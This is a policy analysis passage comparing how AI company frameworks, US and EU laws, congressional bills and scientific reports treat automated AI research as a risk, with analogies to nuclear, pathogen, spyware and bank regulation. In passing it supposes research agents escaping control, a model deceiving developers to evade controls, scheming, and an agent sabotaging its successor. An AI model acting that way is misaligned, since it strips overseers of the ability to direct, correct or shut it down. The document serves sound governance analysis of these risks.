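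The tests based on replacing people vary in how demanding they are. Google DeepMind's 2025 test required a model to replace only one team at a time, while Anthropic's requires models to replace every researcher and research engineer in the company. Models could therefore meet Google DeepMind's test well before they meet Anthropic's.

Amazon's 2025 framework lists automated AI research as a separate critical capability, alongside cyberattack and biological and similar weapons. Amazon attributes the danger largely to what this research might produce, such as better weapons and new methods of attack. Microsoft includes AI research under autonomy. The 2025 frameworks from Meta and xAI had no separate category for it. Meta focused on cyberattack and on chemical and biological weapons, and xAI on malicious use and loss of control.

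### What the companies ask of governments

OpenAI's policy proposals follow its own framework fairly closely. Its June 2026 blueprint listed self-improvement alongside cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. A law based on that list could give automated AI research its own category, although lawmakers would still need better thresholds than OpenAI's.

Anthropic gives automated AI research a prominent place in its own policy, but its recommendations to governments have so far focused on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous AI systems, according to its roadmap. The company now believes that policymakers may also need to target the pace of AI development directly, because automated research could move faster than both governance and safety measures. It wrote that "speed itself could become an important risk factor". By 15 January 2027, it will publish either a proposal on the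 pace of development or its reasons for deciding against one.

The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, takes the older approach. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard would suit a model about to help someone make a virus, but it would be much harder to meet for a model whose only dangerous ability was to speed up research, because the catastrophe might depend on a successor that did not yet exist.

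A separate proposal from Anthropic, due on 15 December, will cover outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence. Anthropic wants governments to support deeper access for these evaluators. That access could be more useful for automated AI research than for other risks, because much of the evidence is in the companies' internal records.

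Anthropic is also trying out a small restriction on its own research. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make AI more capable. This is one of the few measures from any developer that apply to automated AI research itself, whether or not a threshold has been reached.

The effect of the 14-day wait depends on how often Anthropic finishes a new model. If it finishes one every three months, the wait takes up about 15% of the time between models. If automation cuts the interval to one month, the wait takes up nearly half, so the restriction would become tighter as progress sped up. But capabilities research can continue with the previous model during the wait, so Anthropic gives up only the difference between the old model and the new one. That difference is small for a minor update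 and large for a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

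## How laws, governments and scientific reports classify it

Anthropic and OpenAI give automated AI research a category of its own, but governments mostly have not. A law or report can name it as a risk, make it part of another risk, list it as a capability to test, or leave it out. Three of the 13 texts in the table below name it as a risk, and none of those three is binding law.

Four of the texts are laws or are based on one. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises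 the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July.

Another four are bills in Congress, and the trackers show none past introduction and referral to committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) covers the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, and its *US HB9477* (2026) covers the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists that bill as introduced. The oldest of the four is Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and LegisLetter dates its last action to 29 September 2025. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

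The other five come from scientists and research bodies. Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of the evidence, with the backing of about 30 governments. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing in March 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework in 2025 and applied it to current models. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), is an early and influential taxonomy.

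| Text | Status | Place of automated AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | Part of loss of control, and a listed source of risk | Providers assess it as a possible cause of losing control |
| California SB 53 | In force | Absent | Counts only if it could lead to a listed catastrophe |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Absent | As in California |
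| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Absent | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Absent from the definition of catastrophic risk | Emergency orders would need an imminent listed catastrophe |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Named, beside cyberattack and weapons | Developers would report it, and it would help decide which models the law covers |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Bill | Capability to be tested | Federal evaluators would test for it under voluntary agreements |
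| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Capability to be analysed | The Energy Department would cover it in a plan for Congress |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Scientific assessment | Absent from the risks, present in the forecasts | It affects how soon the listed risks might arrive |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government research | Capability to be tested | Testers study it with other autonomous abilities |
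| Beijing statement | Non-binding | Named as a red line | No AI should be able to improve itself without human approval and help |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research framework | Named, if "uncontrolled" | Models are assessed on it separately |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Academic taxonomy | Absent | It is spread across other categories |

### The EU's two lists

The Code of Practice lists risks and their sources separately, and it uses "source" in much the same sense as ISO. The sources include 14 kinds of model capability. The tenth covers self-replication and self-improvement, and the eleventh is the ability to automate AI research and development.

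The much shorter list of specified risks consists of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. CSET explains that providers must always assess these four. Automated AI research appears under loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among the possible causes.

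A provider whose model is good at AI research has to consider whether that ability could lead to people losing control of the model, but has no equivalent duty to assess how much the model could accelerate research. An obedient model that doubled the pace of research, and that its operators could still switch off at any moment, would not fit the definition of loss of control.

The Code partly makes up for this by also requiring providers to look for systemic risks beyond the specified four. The examples they must draw on include risks from concentration of power. When providers decide whether something is a systemic risk, they consider whether it could materialise faster than anyone could mitigate it and whether it could trigger other risks. Both descriptions fit automated AI research well, so a provider could reasonably list it as a fifth risk. But the decision is the provider's, and listing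 the risk would give it more work.

Acceleration would also affect the forecasts that providers have to make. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider that sets risk tiers must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached. If its research sped up, it would have to move that date earlier. The Code thus covers some of acceleration's effect on other risks without calling acceleration a risk.

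The AI Act itself comes slightly closer to naming automated AI research. Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, mentions models "training other models" among the risks that international approaches have identified. Recitals help courts and officials interpret a law but don't create duties of their own.

### One American definition in four texts

The text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database of AI legislation, defines catastrophic risk in several steps. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must do one of three things:

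- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats this definition almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the New York version "virtually identical". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes a few changes, none of which adds automated AI research. It adds cyber weapons to the first item, replaces the test of whether the model's help was expert-level with a test of whether it was publicly available, and does not count falls in share prices as property damage.

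Automated AI research can still meet the definition through its results. Suppose a company's research agents develop a new model, and that model helps someone release a nerve agent that kills 60 people. The law covers a developer's "use" of a frontier model as well as its development, and the incident must involve "a frontier model", but not necessarily the one that did the research. A prosecutor could argue that using the research agents contributed materially to the deaths. The definition would apply more directly if a research agent escaped and disabled a hospital network, killing 60 people.

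Fist and colleagues divide the dangers of automated AI research into new capabilities that favour attackers, loss of control, and concentration of power. The American definition can cover the first two if they could lead to enough deaths or damage. It does not cover a company gaining a decisive lead without any of the three listed acts. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including its lawful use of such a lead.

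The single-incident requirement suits a risk factor poorly, because a risk factor can do much of its damage by making moderate incidents more common, and the definition counts only large ones. If faster research led to 20 separate attacks that each seriously injured 40 people, no attack would pass the threshold of 50, though most people would consider 800 injuries a catastrophe.

### What absence means for a developer

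SB 53 still applies to companies that automate AI research, even though its definition of catastrophic risk leaves that research out. The safety frameworks it requires must cover the internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A company that lets agents run its experiments therefore has to consider whether they could escape its control, though it doesn't have to set a threshold for how much of the research they do.

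It is unclear whether SB 53 makes a company's own research category enforceable. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such a category, and the law requires developers to follow their published frameworks. But the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, in the sense above. A company could argue that a promise about the pace of research falls outside that definition and is voluntary. Anthropic could argue this more easily because it keeps a separate compliance document for the California law. Even if a court disagreed, the company could change the promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

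The definition would matter more under the FRONTIER Act, because licensed private organisations would assess whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model sped up AI research, any medicines expected to follow could count as benefits. The loss of time to prepare would count as a risk only as far as it made one of the listed catastrophes more likely, and a concentration of power would not count. The comparison would therefore be somewhat biased in favour of automation.

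The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, and the Secretary could not restrict one merely because it was speeding up research. The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. California, for example, probably could not later require developers to report on automated AI research as a catastrophic risk.

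### Three bills that mention it

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to putting a standalone category into American law. It would require developers to report several kinds of activity to the Commerce Secretary, including evidence that a model can "materially accelerate or automate" the research, engineering or improvement of advanced AI. This provision has its own paragraph, between those on cyberattack and weapons. Rep. Moran, the bill's sponsor, mentions AI systems "accelerating their own development" as one reason for it in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, published by his office.

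Two conditions narrow the paragraph's scope. First, the model must have shown the ability "when unprompted". On a literal reading, this excludes the ordinary case where researchers ask an agent to improve a training method and it succeeds. The paragraphs on cyberattack and weapons have no such condition. The condition may be meant to single out models that start such work on their own initiative, but that is a different and rarer danger. Second, the developer must know or reasonably believe that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety. A company that was sincerely unworried about acceleration would therefore have less to report than a worried one, unless an official could show that its view was unreasonable.

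The bill sets no computing threshold and leaves the Secretary to decide which models it covers, giving particular weight to whether they can do the things on the list. A small model that was very good at AI research could therefore be covered even if it was poor at biology and hacking. Naming automated AI research in the bill would bring in information but few restrictions, because governments generally could not use the reports to regulate the developer except to deal with a risk to national security or public safety or to enforce the reporting duty.

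The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) is entirely about automated AI research but doesn't classify it as a risk. The words "risk" and "harm" don't appear in its provisions. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track trends in AI capabilities that "might contribute to scientific research and development breakthroughs", including the ability to do AI research autonomously. Whenever the institute agreed to test a frontier model before release, the test would have to cover this ability. The developer would also have to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped build the model and how much of that work no human had reviewed.

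The sponsors describe the bill in much more alarming terms than its text does. Rep. George Whitesides's office presents it as a way to reduce the risk of superintelligent AI, and he warns that "small glitches can snowball" when machines train machines. Because the bill's wording is neutral, members of Congress who disagree about that danger can still agree to measure the ability. The bill's weakness is that it applies only to developers who choose to sign a testing agreement.

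The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would require testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would test for "adverse AI incidents", such as loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming. The department would then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which would have to include an analysis of various capabilities, among them "automated AI development capabilities". The article does not list automated AI research among the incidents. The plan could still lead to strong measures, because it would have to propose standards and licensing requirements based on the test results.

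### Scientific and international texts

The scientific texts disagree more than the laws do. The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction and damage to the labour market as a systemic risk. Automated AI research has no entry, but it is important to the report's discussion of the future. The report says that progress by 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or, if AI begins to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically. Automated AI research therefore adds uncertainty to every chapter on risk, since each danger might arrive sooner than the current trend suggests.

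The UK AI Security Institute treats automated AI research mainly as something to measure. In 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its abilities in biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. The institute's research agenda covers automated AI research under its work on autonomous systems, which is largely about loss of control, and doesn't give it a separate heading.

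The Beijing statement is the strictest of the 13 texts. Its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed five red lines for AI: autonomous replication or improvement, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. Under the first, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems that are equally or more capable, unless humans explicitly approve and assist.

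This red line depends on human involvement, not speed. A company could speed up its progress tenfold without crossing it if people approved the work and took part in it. Full automation would probably cross it even if progress did not speed up, because executives who approved each project would not be assisting with the research. The wording also covers what a system can do, so a company might cross the line by building a capable enough model, even if it never used that model for research. Governments would find such a rule hard to enforce, and the scientists offered it as a shared principle, not a draft law.

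The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 risk analysis lists "uncontrolled" autonomous AI research among seven risk areas. The other six are cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory uses two kinds of threshold: yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which mark intolerable risk. None of the models it tested crossed the yellow line for AI research.

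The word "uncontrolled" makes this category narrower than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, since well-supervised research would fall outside it at any speed. In a 2026 update, the laboratory shifted the category's focus to whether agents pick up bad behaviour as they add to their own memory and tools. This kind of self-modification and automated AI research can each happen without the other. Two frameworks that both list automated AI research may therefore cover quite different things.

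Hendrycks and colleagues sorted catastrophic AI risks into four categories in 2023: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Automated AI research has no category of its own, and its risks would be split among these. Pressure to automate quickly belongs with races, weak supervision inside a company with organisational risks, and an agent that sabotages its successor with rogue AIs. The taxonomy came out before agents did much research at AI companies, which may partly explain the omission. But age does not explain every omission, since California enacted SB 53 without automated AI research two months after the EU included it in its Code.

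### Why counted harms leave it out

Four of the 13 texts define catastrophic risk by a particular number of victims or amount of damage, and none of those four lists automated AI research among its catastrophic risks. Seven of the other nine name it as a risk, a cause of risk or a capability.

The pattern is weaker than a simple count would imply. Legislators copied the definition in the four texts from each other with small changes, so the texts are closer to one observation than to four. The definition's three kinds of conduct also resemble a list in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act adds little evidence, because a law about self-improving AI would be expected to cover it.

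Adding automated AI research as a category would be almost useless if the law still required a minimum level of harm. Suppose California added "conducting AI research without meaningful human oversight" as the fourth item on its list of catastrophic risks and changed nothing else. For the item to apply, a developer would have to foresee more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model did research. Research on software seldom hurts anyone directly. The deaths would come later, from a weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape, which the first three items already cover.

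Counting is not the whole explanation, because the International AI Safety Report and Hendrycks and colleagues count nothing and still have no category for automated AI research. Like the American laws, they mostly classify the ways people can be harmed, while the texts that name automated AI research mostly classify what models can do. The EU's Code is the best evidence for this distinction because it classifies both. It lists automated AI research as a separate item among the capabilities but only mentions it within another item among the risks.

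The consequences of listing a risk probably also affect which risks are listed. The FRONTIER Act would impose fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and let the government suspend a model, so its sponsors had good reason to keep the definition of catastrophic risk narrow. Having to answer questions or take an extra test is a much smaller burden on a developer. The Beijing statement would forbid far more than any of the laws, but its signatories had no power to enforce it.

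American legislators have been willing to make some warning signs reportable even when nobody has been hurt. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, but the FRONTIER Act would remove that condition. Legislators could also add a warning sign for automated AI research, though it would be harder to define because automation builds up over months rather than happening on a particular day, as a theft does.

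### Which lists can grow

Some of these texts would be much easier to change than others. SB 53 requires annual recommendations from California's technology department from 1 January 2027, but these cover only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of catastrophic risk. Officials could not add a risk under the FRONTIER Act either. Illinois's emergency management agency has a wider remit, as it is to recommend any updates to the law in its annual reports, but the first report is not due until 2029.

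An earlier California bill, SB 1047, covered weapons, cyberattack and autonomous crimes, as well as other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. That last clause could have covered a danger nobody had foreseen, though it would still have required a harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue regulations adding any other capability or incident related to serious harm. The Secretary could use this power to cover research that staff had asked a model to do, which the "unprompted" condition seems to exclude. In Europe, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the Code recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If the pace of AI progress doubled, about four years' worth of progress at the old rate would occur in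 the two years between reviews.

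## Earlier cases of regulating technologies that make other hazards worse

No government has yet restricted automated AI research. But governments have long controlled other activities that are not deadly in themselves, such as enriching uranium or borrowing money to buy bonds, because of what might follow from them. These controls have had very mixed results, and the reasons help predict how well similar controls on AI research would work.

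### Uranium enrichment and reprocessing

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb typically needs about 90%, but the same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium to either level. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and that plutonium can go into new fuel or into a weapon.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows countries without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes but not for weapons. They must declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none goes missing. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for a first bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much readily usable material within a month. After India tested a bomb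 in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrain sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

The percentages are misleading as a guide to how close a country is to a bomb. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work, using the value function

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

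where x is the share of uranium-235. The work equals the value of the product and the waste minus the value of the uranium fed in, each multiplied by its mass. Making a kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3% left in the waste, takes about 193 units of work. Reaching 4%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, accounts for 143 of those units, or 74% of the total. By 20% enrichment a country has done 92% of the work, and by 60% it has done 98%. For this reason the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped the country's stockpile and its centrifuges as well as the level of enrichment.

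In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Nuclear controls are only part of the reason, since American security guarantees gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb. Inspectors visiting Iraq's declared sites didn't uncover its hidden enrichment programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Detection doesn't guarantee a remedy, however. Iran openly began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, three years after the United States left the 2015 agreement limiting its nuclear programme.

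A data centre is as hard to hide as many enrichment plants, but inspectors would learn much less from visiting one. At an enrichment plant, they can weigh the uranium that goes in and compare it with what comes out. A chip running a research agent looks the same as a chip answering customers' questions, and a better training method has no weight and can be copied for free. But the separative work figures are still relevant to AI, because a threshold set at full automation might seem far away when a company had already done most of the work needed to reach it.

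### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2012 two research teams published experiments in which they altered H5N1 bird flu until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in studies of respiratory disease. The teams learned which mutations to watch for in nature, but they had to create a more dangerous virus to do so.

The U.S. government (2014) paused new funding for some of this "gain-of-function" research that October, citing recent safety incidents. The pause covered projects that might be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals through the air. Officials planned to replace it with a permanent policy in less than a year, but it lasted more than three years, until NIH lifted it in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research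 Projects* (2017).

The 2017 framework that followed kept the phrase "reasonably anticipated" and required funding agencies to refer the riskiest proposals to the health department for extra review. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), by the office that audits the government for Congress, found that the department had never set a standard for interpreting the phrase, so the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. According to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, published by the department's preparedness office, reviewers considered only four projects. They approved two with changes and rejected the risky parts of the others. The low number could mean that such experiments are rare or that agencies seldom referred them.

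The government has since rewritten the rules twice. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that a new policy would cover more experiments, though fewer than an earlier proposal. Agencies had until May 2025 to prepare for it. That month, President Trump ordered that the policy be replaced and that funding be suspended in the meantime.

The suspension showed how much research a broad definition can cover. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other infections, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among more than 40 suspended awards. Most used standard techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics or evades the immune system. The group says that a senior official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) overrode staff who had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe. NIH says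 in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* that staff had been asked for every project that could qualify and had wrongly shortened the list. On either account, people at the same agency produced different lists from the same definition.

The newest rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026. They replace lists of pathogens and experiments with a judgement about risk. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, if it could also do serious harm to society. Research that only has the potential to achieve such an outcome goes to an independent board, which should normally decide within 90 days. Scientists must attest that they have checked their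 own proposals, and the board may audit up to a quarter of those they declare safe. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy generally does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it involves designing a new pathogen. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the pathogen in a laboratory. This boundary is much clearer than one based on a forecast of what an experiment might produce, but it relies on a physical step that AI research doesn't have.

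Few people seem satisfied with the rest of the definition, and twelve years after the pause, people still disagree about what to call the research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the broad categories will impede the response to future outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, but according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that this research carries risks of accident and misuse, but no agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines and treatments.

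Automated AI research presents the same difficulty, because a regulator would have to predict what the research will lead to. The main difference is who funds the work. The US government can easily restrict pathogen research because it funds so much of it, and it only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to follow the rules. AI companies fund their own research, so the government has no grants to withhold. A virologist also writes a proposal and then spends years on the work, while a company's AI agents may start a new experiment every few minutes, which is too many for anyone to review one at a time.

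### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2013) that coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with military uses. It can't bind its members, which each write their own rules. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments had used Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France then persuaded the group to add "intrusion software" to its control lists in 2013 (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

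The definition covered software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections. To qualify, the software also had to extract or alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that the program followed outside instructions. The group controlled the tools for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It did not control the software itself, apparently because that would have stopped researchers from sharing malware samples and newly discovered flaws.

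Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* that software advances when programmers automate what they used to write by hand, so a rule aimed at tools that generate software hinders progress in defence as well as attack. They gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that diverts a running program into new code. Malware authors use it, but engineers use the same technique to debug programs and patch old systems. They also cited software that automatically builds a working attack on a flaw, which proves the flaw is dangerous, so developers know to fix it first.

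Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, added that a program has no "standard" path except the one its developers had in mind. The Arrangement's definition therefore depended on developers' intentions, although it was meant to describe technology without reference to anyone's intentions.

The three researchers go too far when they say that all innovative software is intrusion software in the long run, and an export licence is not a ban. But large security companies such as Symantec and FireEye made similar complaints when the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015. The department said companies would need licences to export commercial penetration-testing products, which imitate attacks to find weaknesses. Human rights and internet freedom groups also opposed the rule, although it was meant to protect dissidents, and the department withdrew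 it.

American negotiators failed to get the international wording changed in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The amendments narrowed the control on software to products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, and excluded updates that a system's owner had authorised. They also exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. Hinck pointed out that the broad definition of intrusion software remained, so it was unclear what would happen to defensive tools outside the exemptions. The American rule took effect in March 2022 and, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, requires a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies.

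Evidence that the controls did much to stop the spyware trade is hard to find. The EU adopted them in 2015, but reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators continued. In November 2021 the United States took a simpler approach, putting NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, on a trade blacklist by name. Officials needed evidence of what NSO's customers had done with its products, but not a definition that separated spyware from debuggers.

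A rule on automated AI research would also target tools that speed up software development, and safety researchers would need the same tools. Legislators could exempt safety work, as the 2017 amendments exempted vulnerability disclosure, but a method that makes an agent more reliable often makes it more useful for capabilities research too. The rule would affect fewer people than the Wassenaar controls did, because only a few companies do frontier AI research, while researchers all over the world write security tools and send them across borders. A size threshold would exempt individual programmers, whom the Wassenaar wording covered.

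### Financial leverage

Leverage is the use of borrowed money to buy assets. Suppose a bank buys $100 of assets with $4 of its own capital and $96 of borrowed money. If the assets lose 3% of their value, the bank loses three quarters of its capital. If they lose 5%, it is insolvent. With $10 of capital, it would survive either loss. Borrowing multiplies the damage from a fall in asset values, even though it does not cause the fall, and a bank that sells assets in a panic pushes down prices for everyone else.

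Since 1988 an international committee of bank supervisors in Basel has set minimum capital requirements for banks, originally 8% of a bank's assets after adjusting for risk. The risk adjustment turned out to be the weak point, because the standard method under the second version of the rules gave top-rated mortgage securities a weight of 20%. A bank could therefore hold $100 of them with only $1.60 of capital. Many of these securities collapsed in value in 2007 and 2008. The third version kept the risk weights but added a minimum of 3% of total exposures, whatever their risk, which a bank can't reduce by choosing assets with low risk weights.

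Banks could also make themselves look less indebted than they were. In 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers used an accounting device called Repo 105 to take about $50 billion off its balance sheet just before it reported its results, and brought the assets back a few days later. An AI company that had to report its use of research agents every quarter could similarly pause them just before each report. Continuous records would be harder to manipulate.

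Regulators have also argued about whether to supervise particular firms or activities. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a council that could designate a company other than a bank as a threat to the financial system and place it under stricter supervision. The council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. GE Capital sold most of its business and escaped the designation, which was arguably a success for the policy. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not assessed how likely the company was to get into trouble or considered what the designation would cost it. By the end of 2018 none of the four was still designated. In 2019 the council decided to deal with risky activities first and designate companies only as a last resort, and in 2023 it reversed that decision.

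A rule on activities covers companies that nobody thought to designate, but companies can sometimes avoid it by doing the same thing in another legal form. Since 1974, investors in the United States have generally been allowed to borrow at most half the price of shares from their brokers. The investment firm Archegos avoided this limit by using swaps, contracts that paid it the gains on shares that banks held. When its bets failed in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion.

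Capital rules have made banks safer. Large banks now have much more capital than they did in 2008, and they came through the market panic of March 2020, though central banks gave markets enormous support. But some of the risk has moved to investment funds with lighter regulation, and the financial system as a whole is still not safe.

Financial leverage is easier to regulate than automated AI research for two reasons. Accountants have agreed rules for measuring assets and capital, but there is no agreed way to measure the acceleration of AI research. Supervisors can also use past crises to estimate how much capital a bank needs, whereas there has never been an intelligence explosion from which to estimate how many safeguards an AI company needs.

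### When the controls worked

Controls worked best for enrichment and worst for intrusion software, with the other two cases in between. The difference depends mostly on whether the activity has to pass through a chokepoint, whether a regulator can observe it, how many actors there are, and whether people agree on the harm. The scores below are rough judgements on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). A high total would not make up for a zero on a condition that a particular rule depends on.

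| | Narrow chokepoint | Observable activity | Few actors | Agreement on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pathogen research | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Intrusion software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Financial leverage | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Automated AI research | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Automated AI research scores 1 on the chokepoint criterion. Frontier developers need large numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make and whose export the United States already restricts. But the same chips also serve ordinary customers, and Anthropic's December disclosure showed that a company can advance the frontier with less training compute than most outsiders had assumed. Chip supply still limits frontier developers, but it may be limiting them less than before.

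Automated AI research scores 1 for **observability**. AI companies keep detailed logs of what their agents do, so an inspector with full access could learn a lot. Outsiders see almost nothing, and even METR, with unusual access, could not give a precise figure for acceleration. Bank supervisors also depend on internal records, but they have legal powers to demand them and decades of practice in reading them.

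Automated AI research scores 2 on **few actors**. A handful of companies in the United States and China do most frontier research. This concentration is the strongest argument that controls could work, but it may not last. The best open-weight models are only months behind, and once they can do research well, many more organisations could automate their own research.

Automated AI research scores 0 for agreement on the harm. Almost everyone agrees that an engineered pandemic would be terrible, but people disagree about whether faster AI research would make one more likely, and about whether acceleration is bad at all. Many want the medicines and other products it might bring. By contrast, Hiroshima had shown the danger before uranium enrichment was regulated, and stricter bank capital rules followed a financial crisis. A serious accident at a company with automated research could raise this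 score quickly.

Automated AI research most resembles financial leverage. Both amplify dangers that come from elsewhere, both are useful in moderate amounts, and both are carried out by private companies that hold the records showing how much risk they are taking. Automated AI research resembles pathogen research mainly because it is hard to define what regulation should cover, and it differs from uranium enrichment because it has no physical product.

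If the resemblance holds, regulators should look for the equivalent of a capital requirement. A bank that borrows more has to hold more capital. Similarly, an AI company that automated more of its research could be required to employ more people who understand that research, test its models more often and keep more computing power for monitoring. Regulators would probably need a crude measure, such as the total computing power that research agents use, to back up more refined measures that companies could manipulate. The agents' running time is a poor measure of progress, but a company required to keep continuous records would find it hard to disguise for long.

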